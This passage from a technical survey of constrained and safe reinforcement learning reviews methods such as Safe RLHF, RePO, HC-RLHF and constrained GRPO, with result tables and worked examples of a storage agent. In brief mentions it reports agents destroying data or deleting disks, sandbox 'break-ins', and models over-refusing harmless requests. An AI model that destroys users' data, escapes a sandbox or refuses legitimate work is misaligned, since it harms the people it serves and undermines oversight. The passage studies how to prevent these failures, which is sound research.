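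Sauté RL includes the remaining budget in the state. The robot starts each episode with 25 units, loses one for each unsafe step, and receives a large penalty instead of its reward once the units are gone. It can cut a corner when it has 20 units left, but should take the long way round when it has one. The limit therefore applies to each episode and not just to the average across episodes. However, the remaining budget gives no useful warning of a harm that must never happen, because it stays the same until the harm occurs, as when the storage agent destroys the data.

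### Tests of tail-risk methods

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, gradually lowers α and oversamples bad conditions. It improved the worst outcomes in simulated driving and resource allocation as well as in the guarded maze.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to the cost constraint. Its method, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to costs above the average and takes a high quantile of the excess. The average cost plus this quantile must stay within the budget. If the quantile is 10, a budget of 25 allows an average cost of at most 15. EVO also replays extreme samples more often and reuses samples from earlier policies, because extremes become scarcer as the policy improves.

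Gao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds. On navigation tasks, EVO's average cost started above the limit of 25, quickly dropped below it and stayed there. EVO's return was similar to CPO's, but CPO exceeded the limit on one of the tasks. Sauté RL had a lower return. Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations for EVO, but their curves show average cost, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit.

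EVO's fit to the tail of the cost distribution worked with as few as 10 samples on one task but needed more than 20 on another. EVO can use so few samples because it counts any cost above the average as part of the tail, a low threshold for extreme value theory. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can fail when extreme costs differ little from normal ones.

Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, with the constraint that at most 2% of episodes may have a cost above h, using 30 seeds per method. In EcoAnt, a walking robot incurs a cost at every step for the energy it uses. PointGoal is a remake of the Safety Gym task, and IcyLake is the small icy grid on which they had compared the estimators. Each table cell below gives the share of episodes with a cost above h, then the average return, both measured over the second half of training.

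| Method | EcoAnt (h = 150) | PointGoal (h = 100) | IcyLake (h = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| CPO, counting episodes over h | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

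Canary was the only method whose average was below 2% on all three tasks, and 82 of its 90 runs met the limit. It earned 6% of PPO's return on the first two tasks, and on IcyLake it earned about a quarter less than CPO with a CVaR limit did at 2.0%.

No run on EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied Canary's own constraint, but the runs still met the 2% limit because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have understated the share of costly episodes on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

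### Safety gains without anticipation

In driving simulators, the cost usually appears only at the moment of collision. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to provide an earlier warning using CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They compared simulator frames with descriptions of good driving and of an imminent crash. The policy received a small bonus for matches with good driving, and they used the average match with the crash descriptions in updating the Lagrange multiplier.

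An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. On the hardest of three traffic settings, catastrophes fell from 31.6% of episodes with plain PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4%. They rose from 26.0% to 28.0% on the medium setting, which is within the noise, and from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easy one.

The size of the 12-point safety improvement on the hard setting is uncertain, because two sets of training runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 percentage points there. Also, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove.

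On a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the CLIP scores rose before a collision. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was between 0.15 and 0.50, so the scores tended to be lower just before contact. Even an accurate warning would not have helped the multiplier, because its update averages the scores over all the episodes in a training round and so discards their timing. The CLIP term tightened the budget of 25 by about 0.001.

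The racing task also shows why cost alone is a poor measure of safety. No policy completed a stage of the track in 1,000 test episodes, and the methods whose cars travelled farther had higher average costs (a correlation of 0.98), so a car that never moved would have been rated the safest.

### Which benchmark conditions hold for language-model agents

These experiments share five conditions that make constraints easier to learn.

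**Frequent costs.** Serious agent harms are too rare to meet this condition. A Safety Gym batch for Point contains 30 episodes, in which a policy exactly on budget takes about 750 unsafe steps. The improved storage agent destroys data in 1 of 10,000 episodes, so most of its batches contain no data loss. A 2% limit, which Tangri and Calliess treat as strict, is 200 times that rate. Milder and more common faults, such as skipped backup checks, are closer in frequency to the benchmark costs.

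Experiments in simulated control rely on simulators that can run many episodes quickly, which language-model agents have only for some tasks. Ray and colleagues trained for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) with the Point and Car robots and 100 million steps (100,000 episodes) with Doggo. For an agent whose tasks take ten hours each, even 10,000 episodes would take 100,000 hours of running time. Short coding tasks take much less time, and a sandbox can reset them exactly. Sandboxes are less faithful when tasks involve other people. Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would fall short for human–AI interaction and that training would have to move into the real world.

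Harm during training is acceptable only inside a sealed sandbox. A Point robot that stays within its limit on unsafe contacts throughout training still makes about 250,000 of them, and Ray and colleagues note that standard methods which don't store past experience must keep running into danger to learn about it. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's release note for the benchmark, named learning without such accidents as a goal for robots and for internet-based tasks. A sandbox's seal can also fail, as in the Claude break-ins, so someone has to check it.

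The assumption of a small action space fails for text and holds partly for tools. The simulated robot Point chooses two numbers per step and Doggo chooses twelve. Small changes in these numbers usually have small effects, so a robot can learn from grazing a hazard. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and one wrong token can make a command act on the wrong disk. The list of available tools may be short enough for an action mask, but the arguments to each tool are still free text.

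A simulator can compute the cost exactly, for example by detecting when the robot touches a vase, whereas agent training usually has to rely on a monitor or a learned cost model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares true and learned costs on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. With the true cost, PPO-Lagrangian's final costs were 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3 against limits of 20, 35 and 40. With a cost model trained in the standard way, on pairwise comparisons of episodes and safe/unsafe labels, they were 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8, which is 20–35% over the limits.

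Li and colleagues explain that comparisons teach a model which episode is worse but not by how much. In these tasks one collision often leads to several more, so a few episodes have very high costs. The learned model underestimates these costs and therefore the average, so training stops raising the multiplier too early. Their remedy pushes the predicted cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit, and it reduced the true costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Another method that learns its costs from feedback was too cautious. On the goal-reaching task it used only 8.2 of its budget of 20 and earned about a quarter of the return. All of these results assume noiseless, consistent labels, which human raters and monitors of real agents can't provide.

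## Experiments with cost models on single chat responses

The cost of a chat model's harmful answer has to come from human judgement, because no simulator detects the harm as it would a collision. In the simplest case, the model receives one prompt and writes one response, which is the whole episode. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to this setting, and much later work modifies its method. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to score well on the reward model.

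### Separate labels and a zero line

Ordinary RLHF asks people for one overall preference. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh the two. Dai and colleagues asked for the two judgements separately. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators also ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. PPO training on the single preferences improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

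The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(R_A − R_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. That is harmless for a reward, but a budget needs a fixed zero, so the cost model C also learns from the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators ranked response w as more harmful than response l, its loss is

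−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w·C_w) − log σ(s_l·C_l)

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the pair in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which amounts to comparing every response with an imaginary one exactly on the borderline. A score of +3 then means a 95% predicted chance that annotators would call the response harmful, and −3 means 5%.

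On test data, the first cost model ranked 74% of pairs correctly and classified 96% of responses correctly. In later rounds, which included prompts written to provoke harmful answers, classification accuracy fell to about 85%. Using a plain safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness far less than using a cost model trained with the combined loss.

### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first required every possible response to have a cost of at most zero, then relaxed this to a limit on the average cost, as Du and colleagues later did. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. These limits are cost-model scores and can't be converted into harm rates.

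Training uses PPO with separate critics for reward and cost, and both scores arrive at the last token. The multiplier follows the excess cost as in other Lagrangian methods, except that the update acts on its logarithm:

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(J_C − d))

Here α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of recent costs. λ can shrink but never reach zero, so training still slightly favours lower cost even when the model is well within its budget.

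The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, they sampled three to six responses per prompt, had annotators label them, retrained both scorers and ran the constrained PPO step. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that succeeded. The final model is called Beaver-v3.

Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's, on prompts drawn from the harm categories, public datasets and the attacks. Human judges also compared the two models' answers directly, and these comparisons were converted into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual interpretation of Elo ratings, judges would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.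 With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's judgements. This supports using the adaptive multiplier to avoid guessing a weight, but it doesn't show that the multiplier beats the best fixed weight. In theory, with a KL penalty, some fixed weight should do as well as the multiplier, and that weight may lie between those tested.

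The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may also be milder in chat than in robotics. Li and colleagues found that PPO trained on helpfulness alone already beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF won 76.5% and was also more helpful. They attribute this to a positive correlation between helpful and harmless text, whereas a simulated robot that moves faster tends to collide more. Their remedy for underestimated costs raised the harmlessness win rate to 82.1% with almost no change in helpfulness.

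### Safety compensation

When costs can be negative, a model can meet a limit on the average cost while still giving harmful responses. Suppose nine responses cost −1 each and one costs +8. The average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is clearly harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation", because very safe responses offset unsafe ones. They replace each negative cost with zero before averaging, so the ten responses average 0.8 and exceed the limit.

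Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make it safer. When they clipped the costs, the number of unsafe responses in each batch fell.

RePO splits each batch by cost. Responses with cost at or below zero contribute only their reward to the update, and the rest contribute (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average clipped cost (negative costs count as zero), up to a cap, and it never falls. λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense, because the duality results for average-cost budgets require a policy strictly below the budget, and no policy can have an average clipped cost below the budget of zero.

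Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for one goal after the other without reinforcement learning. A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
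| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B clearly shows compensation, with an average cost far below zero even though 23% of responses are above zero. RePO has the largest share of safe responses in every comparison, but the cost model used to count them is the one RePO trained against. The shares are much lower when GPT-4 is the judge, partly because it judged mostly different prompts. The main results measure helpfulness by reward scores and GPT-4's preferences, and they don't test whether the models refuse harmless questions.

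Clipping costs at zero gives the same quantity that appears in the CVaR formula for costs when the threshold is zero, but it still treats one response with a cost of +8 like eight responses with a cost of +1. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference model.

### A fixed penalty and a classifier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use clipping but apply it after averaging. Their objective is

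J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d)

with a fixed λ. The ten responses above still average −0.1 and incur no penalty, so safety compensation remains. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle.

The fixed penalty removes the dual update. In the storage example, an ordinary penalty has to lie between 5.26 and 800 for the careful policy to score highest. With the clipped average, any λ above 5.26 leaves the agent at its 0.5% budget, because harm below the budget is not penalized. A rough guess at λ is therefore enough, as long as it is high. Pandit and colleagues prove a related bound, that the excess over the budget is at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. In practice they chose a moderate λ by trying several values. For rare harms, the penalty would apply only in the occasional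 batch that contains one.

They also replaced the cost model because they believe that ranking pairs distorts the zero line. Five responses produce ten pairs but only five labels, so they think the rankings overwhelm the labels and can push a safe response's score above zero. This does not describe the published Safe RLHF loss, which includes two label terms for every pair, one for each response. If the worst-ranked of several safe responses scores zero, each label term pulls its score down with strength 0.5, while each comparison with a lower-scoring safe response pushes it up with less than 0.5. With consistent labels, its score therefore settles below zero.

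Pandit and colleagues' evidence of false alarms is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. One answer told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It scored 0.80 for harm on the Safe RLHF cost model and 0.05 on their own classifier, which was trained on 2,500 labelled pairs. On 1,000 of Safe RLHF's responses, the original cost model classified only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This is hard to reconcile with the 85% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap. The conversion of costs may also contribute, because Pandit and colleagues report them on a scale from 0 to 1, which the original model doesn't use.

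They also tested over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF model handled 221 of the harmless prompts correctly and the new model 225, so their over-refusal rates were about 12% and 10%. Correct refusals of harmful prompts rose from 179 to 191. When the old cost model was the judge, only 18 of the Safe RLHF model's answers to harmless prompts counted as correct. Despite these false alarms, training with the old cost model apparently did not teach the Safe RLHF model to refuse most harmless questions. One possible reason is that PPO learns from advantages, so when every answer to a prompt gets a high cost, no single answer looks much worse than expected.

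In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, the new model had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 unseen trick prompts, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the new cost model classified these answers. Pandit and colleagues changed the objective and the scorer together, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

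### A safety test before release

None of these methods gives a confidence level for the finished model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one by keeping some prompts out of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train as in Safe RLHF, but limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for the test.
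3. Let the trained model answer the held-out prompts and score the answers with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

For m held-out answers with average cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the bound is

C̄ + t · s / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 15 and a permitted failure probability of 10%, t is about 1.28 and the margin is 0.3. With a limit of zero, a model averaging −0.5 passes and one averaging −0.2 does not. Someone then has to decide what to use instead, and a fallback to the base model could be worse.

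Under the theorem, the method has at most a 10% chance of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The true average cost is the average score the cost model would give over endless prompts of the same kind. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses, changes in prompts after release, or the share of responses that are harmful. Safety compensation can still occur. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and harmful labels, so the data doesn't determine what a cost of zero means.

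In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a model that exceeded the limit. By the rule of three, that puts the failure rate below about 10%, so there were just enough trials to support the promised level. In single runs with stricter limits, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness; the rest were ties. The harmlessness lead is borderline statistically significant.

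The held-out test transfers easily to agents, but the t-based bound does not. Suppose the storage agent has a budget of 1 data loss in 10,000 episodes and a true rate of 3 in 10,000. It has a 30% chance of 4,000 clean test episodes, with no data loss. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the bound is zero and the agent passes. This happens three times as often as the promised 10% limit allows. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a yes-or-no cost, its margin at 4,000 episodes is 1.7 percentage points, or 170 times the budget. Counting clean episodes, as with the rule of three, is more practical.

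### Training without some of the parts

Safe RLHF is expensive because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the chat model, and runs reinforcement learning on top. Several methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to avoid some of this. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best model π for a reward r satisfies

β · log(π / π_ref) = r + a constant for each prompt

where π_ref is the reference model. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the preference formula and fits the model directly to the ranked pairs. A constraint complicates this, because annotators rank by helpfulness or by harm and never by r − λc.

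Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reward and cost models but replace reinforcement learning with DPO. Their method, C-DPO, rescores the existing responses with r − λc, creates new preferences from these scores and runs DPO on them. It then measures the average cost, adjusts λ and repeats. The table gives average reward and cost, with standard deviations for cost, over five responses to each of 2,000 prompts.

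| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B after supervised training | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF, round 1) | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best result because it earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within the limit of zero. But its cost averages −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.70, so almost half of its responses would exceed that limit if the scores were roughly normally distributed. Beaver-v1 ended more than 11 points below its limit and gave up most of its reward, though it came from a different base model. Training on helpfulness alone raised the cost here, which contradicts the finding by Li and colleagues that helpfulness and safety support each other in chat. How strongly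 the two goals conflict apparently depends on the data and the starting model.

Du and colleagues remove the scorers too. They first train a helpful model with ordinary DPO, whose probabilities imply r. The final model's probabilities should imply r − λc, so subtracting this from r and dividing by λ gives an implied cost. They train the final model until this implied cost matches the harmlessness rankings. Rankings don't show whether a response is safe, so the theoretical version also asks people whether sampled responses are safe and uses their answers to update λ. In their experiments, they either fixed λ at values from 1 to 4 or updated it with the cost model that Dai and colleagues had released. The method fits on a single 96 GB processor, but Beaver-v3's training does not. It scored below Beaver-v3 on the standard test set and above every other model compared on TruthfulQA, a benchmark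 of questions that invite common falsehoods.

SafeDPO trains only one model. According to *BSO* (2026), it finds pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swaps them so that the safe one is preferred, and adds an extra margin to those pairs. The designer tunes this margin, which *BSO* calls a heuristic, but does not set a budget. Du and colleagues report clearly better results than SafeDPO and attribute its weakness to inefficient learning about cost.

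LARA, an inference-time method from Chittepu and colleagues (2026), corrects a chat model's responses without changing its weights. It estimates the multiplier λ from the model's responses to a small set of prompts, using the binary search described earlier. In its best-performing form, it then samples several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. On Llama-3.2-3B, this form beat the other inference-time methods at the calibrated λ of 0.6. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off.

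| Method | What it trains | Reinforcement learning | How it sets λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, chat model | Yes | Updates it during training |
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, chat model | No | Updates it between DPO runs |
| Primal-dual DPO | Helpful model, final chat model | No | Fixes it, or updates it with a borrowed cost model |
| SafeDPO | Chat model | No | Has none |
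| LARA | Reward model, cost model | No | Calibrates it once |

The choice of judge affects all these comparisons. Raising λ from zero to far above the calibrated value made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of LARA's responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Safe RLHF scorers, and concluded that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into general quality. They therefore recommend the Safe RLHF scorers. But those scorers were trained on the same kind of annotations as the models under test, so their favorable ratings of the method are weak evidence that readers would notice the gain in safety.

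### From one response to a long episode

Chat experiments provide many harmful responses to learn from. At Alpaca's rate on the evaluation prompts, a batch of 1,024 responses would contain about 540 harmful ones, and even Beaver-v3 would produce about 25. By contrast, the improved storage agent averages 0.1 data losses per batch. The evaluation prompts are provocative, and such prompts are less common in ordinary use, so Beaver-v3's rate of 2.45% is not an estimate of harm in deployment.

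An annotator can also see the harm in a chat response by reading it, for example when it explains how to launder money. By contrast, a storage agent's last message might read "I removed the unused disks" whether or not one of them held the only copy of a database. A cost model for agents would need the commands, their results and often facts from outside the transcript, such as whether a backup existed. Labeling would take longer, and annotators would probably disagree more.

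Each chat episode gets one score, as agent episodes often do, but it is short. The Safe RLHF scorers take at most 512 tokens as input, so a critic has to spread the final cost over only those tokens. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single turns as a limitation and also recommend checks before and after the model's response.

Chat training also nearly always lets the model satisfy the constraint easily by refusing, which is the right answer to a truly harmful prompt. The agent failures described earlier, such as the false murder tip and the deleted files, happened during ordinary tasks that the agent was supposed to do. A cost model trained on harmful requests would not flag a request to tidy a cloud project, and an agent that learned to refuse such requests would be useless. XSTest comes closest to measuring this problem, but its prompts only sound dangerous, whereas tidying a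 cloud project is both legitimate and risky.

Safety compensation matters less when the cost is 0 or 1, because there are no negative costs to clip. It matters again when engineers replace the yes-or-no cost with a learned score to get a denser signal. For example, a storage agent that received a cost of −1 for each tidy project could offset the cost of deleting a database. A learned cost for agents should therefore either have no negative values or clip them to zero.

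LARA chooses among finished responses, which works for chat because unread text does no damage. Using this method for an agent would require running several complete episodes in a resettable copy of the environment and carrying out only the best one in the real environment. Otherwise, the rejected episodes could already have done damage, such as deleting a disk.

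## Experiments with multipliers in group-normalised training

Safe RLHF used PPO, but many later projects use GRPO. Putting r − λc through GRPO's advantage formula, the obvious way to add a budget, undoes much of λ's effect because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which also depends on λ.

### How the division cancels the multiplier

Han describes the clearest case in *Safety as a Budget*. On a prompt that asks for something harmful, the reward is 1 − p, where p is a scorer's probability that the response helps with the request. The penalty is λp, so attempt i scores

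1 − p_i − λp_i = 1 − (1 + λ)p_i

With p̄ and σ_p as the group's mean and standard deviation of p, the advantage is

A_i = −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄) / ((1 + λ)σ_p) = −(p_i − p̄) / σ_p

The factor 1 + λ drops out, so the policy gets the same update whether λ is 0 or 10.

When reward and cost measure different things, the cancellation is only partial. Suppose the storage agent makes eight attempts at one task. Five succeed cleanly, two fail without doing damage, and one succeeds but destroys data. The table gives the advantages the GRPO formula produces from r − λc.

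| λ | Clean success | Harmless failure | Success with data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 5.26 | +0.53 | −0.05 | −2.56 |
| 50 | +0.40 | +0.33 | −2.64 |

Raising λ from 5.26 to 50 nearly erases the difference in advantage between a success and a harmless failure, so the agent stops learning to do the task. The increase hardly changes the advantage of the data loss, which cannot fall below −2.65.

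A small λ causes the opposite error. If all eight attempts succeed and one destroys data, the attempts differ only in cost. After normalisation, the destructive attempt scores −2.65 for any λ above zero, so its penalty is the same at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1,000.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues derive the general rule in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The effective weight on the standardised cost is λσ_c/σ_S, where σ_c is the group's standard deviation of the cost and σ_S that of the combined score. This weight therefore varies from group to group, and changing one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. *GDPO* (2026) describes a related loss of information when training adds several rewards together. For example, two attempts with total scores of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 2.

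### Standardising reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues standardise each component within the group first and apply the multipliers afterwards. With one constraint, the advantage is

A_i = (1 − λ)(r_i − r̄)/σ_r − λ(c_i − c̄)/σ_c

where λ lies between 0 and 1, so that the weights always add up to 1. Now λ is no longer in any denominator.

Their simplest test is a 10 × 10 grid in which 20% of the tiles are lava. An agent has to reach a random goal within 80 steps while its battery drains, and it can recharge by standing still. One constraint limits lava contact and the other limits running the battery below 10%, each with a budget of 1%. Training used 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, with five random seeds. When the researchers combined reward and costs before standardising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the learned multipliers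 were small. When they standardised reward and costs separately, the rates rose to the budgets, the agent used the allowed violations to reach the goal, and results varied less between seeds. In a further test with fixed weights, the combined version avoided lava almost completely even at the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, as expected from the small-λ case above.

The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans four seconds of driving. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table shows results on hard test scenes. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the car breaks any of the main rules.

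| Method | No at-fault collision, real scenes | On drivable area, real scenes | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
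| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate standardisation helped, but the car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of real scenes, seven times the budget. PPO-Lagrangian avoided collisions better and scored higher on synthetic scenes, which start the car from a bad position, but it needed a critic built from a second 3-billion-parameter model. In the combined version, the weight on the drivable-area constraint rose almost to its maximum of 1 during training, but compliance stayed below the target while progress along the route kept increasing.

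One experiment on grade-school mathematics problems rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint, with required rates of 75%, 90% and 95% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Standardising the components separately gave 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% correct answers on the test set, compared with 64.0%, 75.1% and 73.1% when the components were combined before standardising. The models had met all three targets on the training problems but met none on the test problems, so even a constraint that is correctly enforced in training may not hold on new tasks.

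Girgis and colleagues point out that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian objective exactly. Its λ weighs standard deviations against each other, so designers can't read it as the number of successes gained per extra harm. An infeasible constraint can also dominate the weights and stall progress on the others. *SafeDojo* later adopted separate standardising for robot control. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a clinical agent trained this way still missed 82.1% of required referrals.

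### Two budgets and a biased scorer

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, with separate 10% budgets for harmful help and for refusing harmless requests. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored each response on yes/no questions, and its probabilities served as the costs. The dual update compared the average scores with the budgets and kept each multiplier between 0 and 10.

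A scorer can rank responses well and still get the average wrong. Let ε be the budget and b the scorer's bias, meaning its average score minus the true rate. Han shows that, apart from noise, a multiplier can come to rest in only three states:

- **Settled:** λ stops between 0 and its cap, and the true rate is ε − b.
- **Switched off:** λ is 0, and the true rate is at or below ε − b.
- **Saturated:** λ is at its cap, and the true rate is at or above ε − b.

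The scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the 10% budget would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. By step 80 the multiplier had risen to 2.8, although the model refused only 2% of harmless requests according to an independent judge. The multiplier also pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the harm budget.

Han corrected the scores with a rising step function fitted to about 200 labelled training responses per question, which cut the bias to about 0.01. Han used the corrected scores in the penalties and multiplier updates but kept the raw scores in the base reward. A step function gives many responses the same value, which erases comparisons within a group.

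The table shows averages over three seeds. Harm is the share of harmful responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han kept out of training, and over-refusal is measured on 100 harmless prompts.

| How advantages are computed | Budgets | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Combined, then standardised | Calibrated | 10.2% | Not reported |
| Standardised separately | Uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% |
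| Standardised separately | Calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Not divided by the standard deviation | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Not divided by the standard deviation | Uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Not divided by the standard deviation | Calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% |

In the run where standardising cancelled the multiplier, λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm was no lower in any seed than it was without a budget. Harm fell from 8.9% to 4.8% only with both fixes, separate standardising and calibration. Over-refusal rose by fewer than three requests in 100 and was at most 2% on a larger set of 400. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of harmless requests.

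These harm rates don't test whether the 10% budget holds, because Han applied it to training prompts chosen for their difficulty, and standard GRPO was already below 10% on the held-out set. On HADES, an unfamiliar benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, the calibrated budgets reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above 10%. The measured harm rate also depends on the judge. For one calibrated model, it was 7.1% with the main judge, 12.6% with a stricter judge that could see the images, and 8.2% when estimated from one human annotator's labels. The calibrated model was safer than the uncalibrated one by all three measures.

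A separate experiment tested the three states by distorting the probabilities from another scorer, a decision model called Jev. The distorted probabilities were used only in the penalties and multiplier updates. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 inflates it (0.2 becomes 0.62), and cubing it shrinks it (0.2 becomes 0.008). Neither transformation changes the ranking of responses. Harm rates below are averages over three seeds, and over-refusal figures are from one seed.

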